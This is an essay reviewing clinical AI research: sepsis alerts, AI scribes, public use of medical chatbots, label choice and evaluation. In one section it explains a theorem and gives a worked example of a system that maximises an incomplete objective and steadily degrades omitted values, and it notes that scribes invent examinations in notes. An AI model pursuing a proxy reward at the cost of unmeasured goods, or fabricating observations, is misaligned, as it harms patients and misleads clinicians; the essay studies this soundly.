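A model trained to predict the next event can also score well by repeating the past. If a patient's last ten visits include a diabetes code, predicting diabetes at the eleventh will probably be correct but useless. In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) built RAVEN, a model that gives repeated diagnoses less weight during training and predicts all the events of the next visit together. They tested it on first diagnoses of seven diseases and excluded any made within a year of the prediction, because doctors might already have suspected those.

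RAVEN predicted diagnoses within two years with an average AUROC of 0.78. Three models that simulated futures event by event, as Comet does, scored between 0.63 and 0.66. MedGemma, a medical language model that received the coded history as text, scored 0.66. General knowledge of medicine did not make up for the lack of training on patients' histories, though newer language models might do better.

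RAVEN was also limited by its training set of about 900,000 patients. Beyond a certain size, larger models began to fit the peculiarities of those patients and did worse on others. Comet had over a hundred times as many patients, but even its largest version went through the training data about 12 times. A health system has a limited number of patients, so its training data can't be expanded as easily as the vast supply of text available to language models.

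Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026), in *One Loss to Rule Them All*, tested another change to the objective, training models to predict when each type of event would next occur and, for a test, its result. Across 15 tasks at two hospital systems, these models did better on average than models trained only to predict the next event. In a much smaller experiment, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2025), in *Limits of Generative Pre-Training in Structured EMR Trajectories with Irregular Sampling*, trained two models on histories with irregular gaps between visits. Each variable in the simulated futures had a realistic range of values, but the models often failed to preserve the relationships between variables. A simulated patient's blood pressure and drug dose could therefore each be plausible alone but not together.

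### What more coded data cannot supply

Size and better objectives help a model use what the record contains. For anything the record leaves out, the best possible prediction is an average over the possibilities:

P(outcome | record) = Σ P(outcome | record, context) × P(context | record).

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical coded records, but 200 look very ill and have a 30% risk of death, while 800 look well and have a 5% risk. A model that sees only the codes must give them all the same prediction, and the best one is 10%. Training on a billion similar patients would make that estimate more precise, but it would not show which 200 were at higher risk.

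A larger model does better when the context leaves some trace in the structured record, such as the pattern of doctors' orders. Otherwise, somebody has to add another source of information. In Ruth Keller's case, the facts were in several places.

| Fact | Where it was | What a model would need |
|---|---|---|
| A pulse of 108 | A coded field | Vital signs among its inputs |
| Confusion since lunch | The doctor's note, typed late in the shift | The text of the notes |
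| Heart tablets taken every other day | A conversation with the nurse | A recording, or a chance to ask |
| Grey skin | In plain sight | A camera, or an entry by staff |
| The nurse's unease | Unspoken | An answer from the nurse |

### Adding notes to a sepsis model

Language models have made the second row of that table much easier to use. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, measured what notes add to COMPOSER, a sepsis model that the University of California San Diego had already built on coded data. The combined system, COMPOSER-LLM, works in three steps:

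1. COMPOSER calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 every hour. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert at once.
2. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the notes for signs and symptoms such as confusion, fever or chest pain. A separate formula uses these to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis.
3. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the five likeliest conditions and the language model has also found a "suspicion of bacterial infection" in the notes.

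The researchers ran the system silently in two emergency departments for six weeks in 2024. Among 754 visits, COMPOSER alone had a sensitivity of 70.8% and a positive predictive value of 25.1%. Adding the notes left the sensitivity unchanged and raised the positive predictive value to 58.2%, so nurses would have had far fewer false alarms for the same number of detected cases.

The language model did much worse when it had to make the diagnosis itself than when it only had to find symptoms for a formula to weigh. When the researchers asked it directly, in earlier data, whether patients with uncertain scores had sepsis, the system's sensitivity fell to 34.4%. The notes contained the facts both times, so the poorer result was due to the model's limited ability to diagnose from them. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, dates from 2023, and a newer one might not need the formula.

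The gain in positive predictive value is probably smaller than it looks, because the study counted true and false alarms by different rules. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. Suppose the system sends alerts for 50 patients with sepsis and 100 without it, and sepsis ranks first for 45 of those 100. The study's rules would give a value of 50 out of 95, or 53%, but only 50 of the 150 alerts that reached a nurse (33%) would be for patients with sepsis.

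The third step also brings back the problem of Epic's first model. The researchers excluded patients who had already received antibiotics, so the alerts could not follow treatment. But when a note mentions a suspected infection, the person who wrote it usually suspects one. Two physicians on the research team reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the alerts would be useful even for patients without sepsis. It could equally mean that the doctors already suspected an infection, since the system checks for that suspicion before sending many of its alerts. A test of the kind Kamran's team used, limited to the time before the first sign of suspicion, would help distinguish the two explanations.

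Notes also arrive late. COMPOSER-LLM needs at least a partly written note before it can resolve an uncertain score, and Keller's doctor typed the note near the end of the shift.

The quality of the text matters too. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that methods which summarise a whole document can give too much weight to passages that staff have copied from one note to the next. A copied sentence about confusion can make a symptom from Monday look as if it occurred on Thursday. The wording can also carry a judgement. If a note calls Denise, the patient from the cost example who stretched her medicine to save money, "non-compliant", a model will receive her doctor's opinion but no mention of the medicine's price.

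### From speech to note

AI scribes could capture more of what patients tell their doctors. The software records a visit, transcribes it and drafts a note for the clinician to check and sign. But the note keeps only part of the conversation. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 rehabilitation sessions in which therapists wrote their own notes. The sessions averaged 2,189 words and the notes 163, about one word for every 13 spoken.

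Much of what therapists leave out of their notes is small talk or repetition, so a short note may be a good one. Hossain and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an AI draft might lack something in the therapist's note. The scribe may have omitted a fact that somebody said aloud, which a better language model can correct. Or the therapist may have recorded something nobody said, such as how steadily the patient walked, which no model can recover from sound alone.

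To reduce omissions, the paper's method uses a program that lists the medical concepts in the transcript and compares them with the draft. It then prompts a language model to add each missing concept along with the words that support it. This raised the share of the clinician's content that the drafts contained by up to 7 percentage points. However, the method adds every missing concept that the transcript supports, including some that a therapist might have left out on purpose.

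Video captures some of what sound misses. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on 100 simulated conversations about patients' medicines. The scribe recorded 98% of details correctly with video and 81% with sound alone, with 10 omissions and 358 respectively. For the strength and form of each medicine, accuracy was 97% with video and 28% with sound alone, presumably because people showed the packet instead of reading it aloud. Reading a label is much easier than judging whether a patient looks grey, so we can infer little from this result about the fourth row of Keller's table.

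Scribes also add things that did not happen. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and other AI models tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had examined the patient. In one call, the clinician said an examination was impossible, but the note described the rash as if someone had examined it.

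A later reader, or a model trained on the notes, would treat that description as an observation. The emergency physicians in Berdahl's study also documented examinations that observers had not seen. The fault is therefore not new, but scribes could now produce it in many more notes.

The 31.3% figure depends on how strictly the reviewers judged. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same evidence but more lenient instructions, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained an error, which may explain why the results of earlier audits differ so widely. The products also had no access to patients' records, which a hospital's own system would often supply. Excluding the invented names and dates that a record might have prevented, 24.8% of notes contained errors.

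Clinicians' notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe company that found unsupported statements in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits. In an outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers compared 18 pairs of notes and rated the AI versions more thorough (4.56 out of 5 versus 3.94) but slightly less accurate (4.67 versus 4.83). *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found at least one omission in the notes from each of six primary care products, although it rated all the notes good or excellent. An AI scribe may therefore leave a fuller record than a hurried doctor, with some new kinds of error.

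Written text also leaves out how a patient speaks. *Totalitarian Technics* (2025) argues that hesitation, tone and facial expression matter to understanding a patient, and that clinicians will miss them if their attention shifts to the transcription. The essay does not measure this, and transcription could have the opposite effect, since a doctor who no longer types has more time to look at the patient. In a small study, *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, psychologists rated AI notes lower for succinctness than physicians did. The paper tentatively suggests that short summaries had removed social and narrative detail that psychologists need.

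A recorder also captures only what people say near it while it is on. Keller told the nurse about her husband and her tablets. If the doctor had switched on a scribe at the start of the examination, it would have missed both subjects unless someone raised them again.

### When people consult the model themselves

A chatbot can ask for facts that no record contains. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and language models exchange these facts successfully. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. The participants had to decide what care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever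 they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group were as good at choosing the level of care as those with a language model, and better at naming a relevant condition.

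In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they received the whole description. Part of that drop came from what people typed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message contained only some of the important facts, and in 7 of those 16 the person supplied more later.

The larger loss came afterwards, when people used the models' answers to make their decisions. About seven in ten conversations contained a relevant condition, but only about a third of people's final answers did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received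 advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants had all the necessary facts on their screens, so the failure was in exchanging that information. The experiment may have made this harder than it is in real life, because people reading about an invented headache cannot notice new symptoms or feel how bad the pain is. It may also have made the exchange easier, because real patients may be frightened or confused and don't have the relevant facts written out for them.

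Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. They expect newer models to do better on medical questions but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. One reason for caution is that neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor their conversations with simulated patients predicted how well people did with them. The simulated patients, played by a second language model, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants.

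### Asking for the missing fact

*Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a review of clinical AI research by a network of Stanford and Harvard researchers. Language models matched or outperformed doctors in several 2025 studies that gave the models a complete case. In a study by Johri and colleagues, performance fell when models had to ask follow-up questions, as good doctors do, and deal with incomplete information. In another, by McCoy and colleagues, models tended to commit strongly to an answer even when the case was ambiguous, and they reasoned about uncertainty more like medical students than experienced doctors.

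These limits belong to the models tested, not to conversation as a source of information. Handler also describes work by Tu and colleagues in which a system performed at least as well as primary care doctors in simulated consultations. Developers can train a model to ask better questions, and models released in 2026 may already do so, but evidence from 2025 cannot show how well they do it.

A useful test would withhold one decisive fact and record whether the model asks for it. Weiner and Schwartz used actors to test doctors this way, and giving a chatbot the same four cases would allow a direct comparison. The test would also need versions in which nobody can supply the fact, because an unconscious patient's relatives, for example, may not know what tablets he takes. The model should then state the uncertainty instead of guessing.

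### Contextual errors and context switching

Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of contextual error to medical AI in *One Patient, Many Contexts*. They include errors from context that a model misunderstands as well as context that it lacks. They attribute these errors partly to distribution shift and partly to training on textbooks and exam questions that lack the complications of ordinary care.

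As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose context switching, a model's ability to adjust to a new specialty, population, user or set of available data without retraining. A model might classify a tumour from microscope images when they exist, and otherwise from laboratory values and notes. It might follow different guidelines in a region where tuberculosis is common, or explain the same result differently to a surgeon and to a patient. They suggest several ways to build such a system, including a supervising program that passes each task to a specialised model, but the article does not test any of them.

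Li and colleagues give the example of a patient who comes to the emergency department with severe symptoms, often misses routine appointments and has not acted on a referral to a cancer specialist. A system given only this information may recommend a reminder. But the patient may live far from the clinic or be unable to get time off work or child care, and the reminder would then be a contextual error. They propose giving the patient a chatbot that monitors symptoms at home and reports to the clinical team.

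The example combines two problems that need different solutions. If the record shows that the patient has no transport and the model still sends a reminder, the model has misinterpreted the context, and context switching could help. If nobody has asked about transport, even a more adaptable model will lack that information. It could send the patient a question or alert someone who can ask. It could also learn from past patients that missed referrals often have practical causes, but that would not establish which cause applied to this patient.

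A chatbot by itself also wouldn't get the patient to the specialist. Li and colleagues suggest judging such systems partly by whether referrals succeed and patients keep their appointments. By those measures, home monitoring would count as a success only if the patient eventually saw the oncologist.

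## What the cases share and what they imply for specifying objectives

The cases differ in where the missing information entered the problem, and this largely determines what could repair it.

| Case | What was missing | Where it entered | How researchers found it | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and asthma | Patients' risk without extra care | Choice of treatment | Doctors read a rule that looked wrong | A model that doctors could read and edit, in part |
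| Laboratory tests | Why a doctor ordered the test | Reason for recording | They compared the timing of tests with the results | Missing indicators, while ordering habits last |
| Nurses' charting | The nurse's worry | Reason for recording | They looked for it from the start | Showing the whole team a score based on charting |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Signs of sepsis before doctors suspected it | Label, inputs and timing of the evaluation | They counted only scores from before the first order | A clinical label and local training |
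| X-rays | Signs of disease separate from signs of the hospital or treatment | Inputs | They tested other hospitals, matched patients and swapped markers | Sick and healthy patients from the same hospitals |
| Care programmes | Care that patients needed but did not get | Label | They compared patients' health at equal scores | A label based on illness |
| Knee pain | Painful damage that the grade ignores | Label | They compared patients' pain at equal grades | Patients' own pain scores as the label |
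| Suicide risk | What patients think and intend | Inputs | They compared records with questionnaires | Asking the patient |
| Sepsis treatment | Doctors' reasons for each dose, and patients' wishes | Choice of treatment and reward | They examined implausible recommendations | Nothing proven so far |
| Larger models and chatbots | Facts that nobody wrote down or typed | Inputs | They compared full descriptions with real conversations | Clinical notes, for sepsis alerts |

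A high AUROC on held-out patients from the same source revealed none of these problems. Researchers usually found them by using information from outside the model's data, such as a doctor's opinion, a patient's answers or another hospital's images.

### Failures that more data can repair

Training on more patients reduces errors that come from chance, which partly explains why Epic's largest event model did better than smaller ones. But if a hospital gives every asthma patient intensive care and few of them die, a million more of its records won't show how many would die without that care.

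More information about each patient corrects more of these errors. Adding patients' answers improved the prediction of suicide attempts, and adding clinical notes reduced false sepsis alarms. In the invented sepsis example, a coded field for mottled skin would have corrected the fluid recommendation. For the X-ray models, which patients the developers included mattered more than how many.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues (2024), shows that when the label is a proxy, adding an input can make predictions of the true outcome worse. Adding a field for barriers to care had this effect in Denise's case. The care programme needed a different label, and so did the knee model. The pneumonia project needed to predict risk under a stated treatment.

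The sepsis treatment systems need better data and a better target. Fuller records would help separate the effect of a dose from the doctor's reason for giving it, but they would not correct a reward that counts only survival.

Three cases fit this division poorly. In CONCERN, the uneven recording was the useful signal, and more complete automatic charting could destroy it. In the chatbot experiment, people had all the facts, so the failure was in the exchange between person and model. Even a suicide model with excellent inputs would give many false warnings in the general population, because suicide is rare.

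### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that algorithms trained on badly measured proxies can reproduce racial bias on a larger scale. They consider this bias harder to detect than other kinds. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), they had pointed out that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, so a model can magnify existing errors.

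The cost algorithm shows why such errors are hard to detect. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* notes that cost would have passed a conventional validity check, since it reliably measures how much care people use. The error was treating use of care as a measure of need. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe a similar problem outside medicine, where algorithms predict what people do although their designers want to know what people think or want.

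A label can mislead even when it records the right kind of outcome. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) uses "target specification bias" to mean a mismatch between the outcome the labels measure and the outcome decision-makers have in mind. It often arises because labels can record outcomes only under the care patients received.

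Tal distinguishes target specification bias from more familiar errors. If a clerk records a surviving pneumonia patient as dead, that is a data acquisition error. If a test misses a disease that is present, the result is label bias. Target specification bias arises when the record correctly shows that an asthma patient survived after intensive care, but the doctor needs to know the risk without that care. Using cost as a measure of need is proxy bias, because cost and illness are different kinds of quantity. A better label can largely correct proxy bias, but no label records what would have happened to the same patient under different care.

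Tal argues that more data from the same hospital would not reveal the asthma problem, because the hospital would keep treating asthma patients differently from other patients. Data from a hospital with different treatment practices might reveal it, because a different death rate among asthma patients should prompt questions.

Tal's proposed remedy comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from outside influences, which no laboratory can produce. Physicists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal and include the uncertainty in the clock's stated accuracy. Developers of a medical model would likewise define the outcome doctors need, estimate how far the labels depart from it, and report accuracy with a margin of error. By that standard, giving asthma patients higher priority for admission would make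 the pneumonia model both more accurate and fairer, although researchers often assume that improving one worsens the other.

The analogy helps define the target but is less help in measuring the error. Physicists can vary the density of the atoms in a clock and use theory to work out the rest. A hospital can't vary patients' care so freely, and medical theory rarely predicts an individual's response well. A realistic margin of error for asthma patients treated at home, for whom the 1990s data had no cases, might be too wide to be useful. Tal acknowledges that methods for reporting such uncertainty in machine learning are at an early stage.

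### When the objective leaves something out

A model that predicts the wrong outcome makes errors of a fixed kind. A system that acts on an incomplete goal can make things steadily worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when this must happen, using a model in which a person gives a machine an objective and the machine changes the world to increase it. Their result depends on these assumptions:

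1. The person values several attributes of the world, and more of any one is always better.
2. The attributes share a limited resource, so the machine cannot keep increasing one without eventually reducing another.
3. The objective includes only some of the attributes, and the machine pursues it as far as the resource allows.
4. A large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person.
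5. At least one omitted attribute can fall very far.

Under these conditions, the machine eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The fourth condition is also necessary for this guarantee. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's more exact version of that condition, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set for every utility level u. They also prove that if the machine settles in a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum.

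Suppose a care programme has 100 nurse hours a week. Nurses spend x hours on medication checks, which they record, and y hours on problems at home, which they do not. The value to patients is

value = log₁₀(x) + log₁₀(y), with x + y ≤ 100.

Each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before, but a scheduling program rewarded only for x keeps shifting hours toward x.

| Hours on checks (the reward) | Hours on problems at home | Value to patients |
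|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2.95 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.40 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.95 |
| 99 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

At first the program helps, because the nurses had been doing too few checks. A pilot study that ended at 50 hours would look like a success. After that, the reward keeps rising while patients become worse off, and the value falls without limit as y approaches zero. If the hospital guaranteed ten hours for problems at home, the fifth assumption would fail and the value would never drop below its starting level.

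Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing anything the objective omits, so that every gain in the reward is a real gain. This is hard in practice because people would have to protect things they may not have thought to list. The other is to revise the objective regularly. At the start of the example, rewarding checks makes sense because an extra hour of them is worth nine times as much as an extra hour on problems at home. At 50 hours the two are worth the same, and the manager should stop the program or change its reward. The proof for this remedy assumes that the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often people revise its goal. If it might waste resources without limit, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper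 among works on limiting how strongly a system optimises.

The theorem applies more directly to treatment policies than to models that only rank patients. More training can at most make a cost model predict cost perfectly, and the harm depends on how the hospital uses the ranking to assign nurses and other care. A policy that chooses doses changes patients' care directly, so optimizing it further for reward can make that care worse in ways the reward doesn't measure.

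A hospital can pursue an incomplete objective even when its model only makes predictions, if it keeps whichever models and practices score best. In the earlier example, withholding intensive care from frail patients raised a model's AUROC.

The assumptions also limit what the theorem can show about medicine. Goals do not always compete. Prompt treatment of sepsis, for example, may both save a life and prevent disability. A policy with 25 possible doses, under a doctor's supervision, cannot push any quantity very far. The theorem identifies a danger to check for but does not estimate how much harm a particular system would do.

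### Choosing a label and comparing it with others

These arguments suggest specifying the decision first and then choosing a label that fits it. In a talk, *Misuses of Machine Learning in Health Policy*, Mullainathan listed not specifying the decision as a common cause of misuse, because the same prediction can be sound for one decision and highly suspect for another. Predicted cost is useful to an insurer setting a budget but not to a nurse looking for patients who need help. For a sepsis alert, the decision is when to start treatment, and the clinicians whom Weissman and colleagues surveyed would have started it hours before the onset time given by the usual label.

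This rule would have exposed the problems with cost, sepsis billing codes and deaths under mixed treatment, but not the X-ray shortcuts, because a network can still recognise the hospital when the pneumonia labels are correct.

Sometimes the right label is obvious but expensive to collect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes outcomes that nobody can observe from those that are hard to collect, such as a detailed assessment of a person's health needs. When the outcome is only hard to collect, a hospital could assess a sample of patients and check its proxy against the results.

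Developers can also train or test a model on several labels. The same paper argues that an evaluation is more convincing if its conclusion holds for more than one proxy. Comparing labels need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a method that used data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions and find the least biased label. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts what its designers intended or something else.

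One objection is that every label is partial, so a comparison may only replace one arbitrary choice with another. Research on cardiac arrest supports this objection. Many patients are in a coma after their hearts restart, and doctors and families may withdraw life support if recovery seems unlikely. The patient then dies, and nobody can know whether they would have woken.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 such patients, 1,650 of whom (61.7%) had died after withdrawal. They trained ten models, each using a different method to handle the unknown outcomes. Some methods left those patients out, one assumed that none would have recovered, and others used estimates from an international panel of 38 experts. On patients with known outcomes, all ten models had AUROCs between 0.921 and 0.927.

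The models disagreed sharply on the other patients. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as a threshold when discussing withdrawal. Depending on the model, between 0.6% and 52.0% of the patients who had died after withdrawal had a predicted chance at or below that threshold. For 323 patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. One patient's predicted chance was over 70% in one model and under 5% in another. Recalibration could not resolve these disagreements, because the models also ranked patients differently and there were no true outcomes to calibrate against.

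*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting both a model's accuracy on patients with known outcomes and its agreement with experts' estimates for the rest. In 2,497 patients, 1,429 of them with unknowable outcomes, improving the model's agreement with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known cases. An evaluation limited to known cases would not have shown this trade-off. However, the experts may be wrong, and may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment.

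Comparing labels shows where a prediction depends on an assumption that nobody can check, though it can't identify the right label here. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest predicting something less ambitious, such as how experts have judged similar patients or whether they agreed. A family could learn that specialists were divided, which is more useful than a precise figure when another defensible model would give a conflicting one.

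A related problem occurs when only some patients have a label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, from heart tracings. When past decisions determine which patients have a recorded outcome, part of the target can look predictable among those patients even though the tracing holds little information about it.

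### Evaluating before clinicians act

Epic's first sepsis model no longer looked useful once researchers excluded the scores that came after a doctor's first order. Developers can routinely run this test and report how much warning remains. For version 2, Wong and colleagues found that the median correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, depending on the hospital. These figures exclude patients the model missed, so they overstate the warning a typical patient with sepsis would get.

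*Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* separately measures performance on the patients an alert can help most, those with sepsis for whom staff had ordered neither sepsis screening nor a blood culture within half an hour of triage.

The same rule would have exposed the pneumothorax model's flaw if its developers had tested it only on images taken before anyone inserted a drain. It would not have helped in the asthma case, because the pneumonia model's inputs already came from before treatment and the treatment distorted the outcome.

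The evaluation should also match how staff will use the model. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Lichtner (2026) applied models trained on American data to 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The main model's AUROC was 0.67 when every hourly prediction counted, but 0.61 when the evaluation used only one prediction per patient, six hours before onset. Lichtner prefers the hourly method for a system that monitors patients continuously.

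The hourly AUROC fell from 0.84 in the American data to 0.67 in the Berlin data. Some of that drop may come from the label, because the Berlin records had no laboratory cultures and the study inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics. The model also used indicators for missing values, which can reflect one hospital's testing habits. A hospital can't tell from such a drop alone whether the patients, the records or the definition of sepsis changed.

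### Letting a model abstain or ask

With abstention, also called selective prediction, a model gives a result only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise leaves the case to a clinician. Raising the threshold should reduce errors among the results the model gives, but it will give fewer of them. Epic's advice to disregard some early sepsis scores works similarly.

Abstention works only if confidence is reliable for each kind of patient. Suppose a model gives 1,000 diagnoses, each with 90% confidence. Of these, 950 are for common conditions, of which 874 (92%) are correct, and 50 are for rare conditions, of which 26 (52%) are correct. The model appears perfectly calibrated because 900 of the 1,000 diagnoses are correct. But a rule that accepts every answer with 90% confidence would accept 24 wrong diagnoses and 26 right ones for patients with rare conditions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026)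 cites evidence that this uneven calibration can make abstention harmful for under-represented conditions even when the total error looks small.

Clinicians may also misread a missing answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested the common assumption that when an AI system withholds a prediction, clinicians decide as they would without it. Withholding doubtful predictions partly reduced the harm from wrong advice, but clinicians then missed more conditions and undertreated more than they did without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. The effect appeared only in clinicians with no earlier experience of AI, so training might reduce it. A screen that states "not assessed" would be safer than a blank one, though the study does not establish that this would be enough.

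Asking is often better than abstaining, because it can supply the missing fact. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separately evaluates language models on requesting more information from the patient and on passing the case to a clinician. If a patient with worsening asthma has not said whether she can afford her inhaler, a question may settle it in seconds. If she is unconscious, the model should defer. A test that counts both asking and deferring as "no answer" cannot show whether the model chose well. In *DoC* (2026), the model listens to a clinician's conversation and decides at each point whether to commit to a diagnosis or wait. This avoids answering too early, but the model still depends on the clinician to ask about the inhaler.

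Neither abstaining nor asking would have prevented the errors over asthma or cost. Both models had plenty of data and predicted their labels well for the patients concerned, so there was no statistical reason to doubt their predictions. A model's confidence estimates how likely its prediction is to match the label, so a fault in the label does not lower it.

### Monitoring records and judging by outcomes

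Hospitals should also track how often staff record each input, as in the lactate example. This could show whether automatic charting was weakening the signal that CONCERN relies on. But it detects only changes, so it would have missed the bias in using costs to measure need, which was there from the beginning.

The most direct test is whether patients do better when staff use the system. The trials of CONCERN and of the Saudi sepsis alert met this standard, whereas most of the models in the table have only accuracy figures. A system could give accurate, early warnings that speed up treatment and still save few lives. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* analysed 34,087 patients and found that, for many with suspected sepsis, giving antibiotics within the recommended times may not reduce short-term deaths.

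Outcomes are slow and noisy measures, though. Suppose 0.95% of patients die in hospital under usual care, as in the CONCERN trial. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 7,300 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.55%, and about 156,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting a fall of one tenth, to 0.855%. Randomising whole wards usually requires more patients. Few hospitals could run such a trial for every update of a model, so they will have to rely on more immediate measures, such as time to treatment, between occasional large trials.

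Hospitals also have to choose whose outcomes to count. If a surgical unit is judged by the survival of the patients it operates on, it can improve its figures by refusing the sickest. Counting everyone referred to the unit, including those it turned away, removes that incentive.

Critics could object that these rules set too high a standard, since a crude proxy can still beat unaided judgement. Wards with the Saudi checklist alert had fewer deaths, and a suicide model outperformed emergency clinicians who had the same answers. A hospital that waited for a perfect label would miss these gains.

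But a proxy that is better than having no model may still be much worse than an available alternative. Selecting patients by predicted cost captured three and a half times as many active chronic conditions as random selection would have, yet a model trained on the same records to predict illness did even better.
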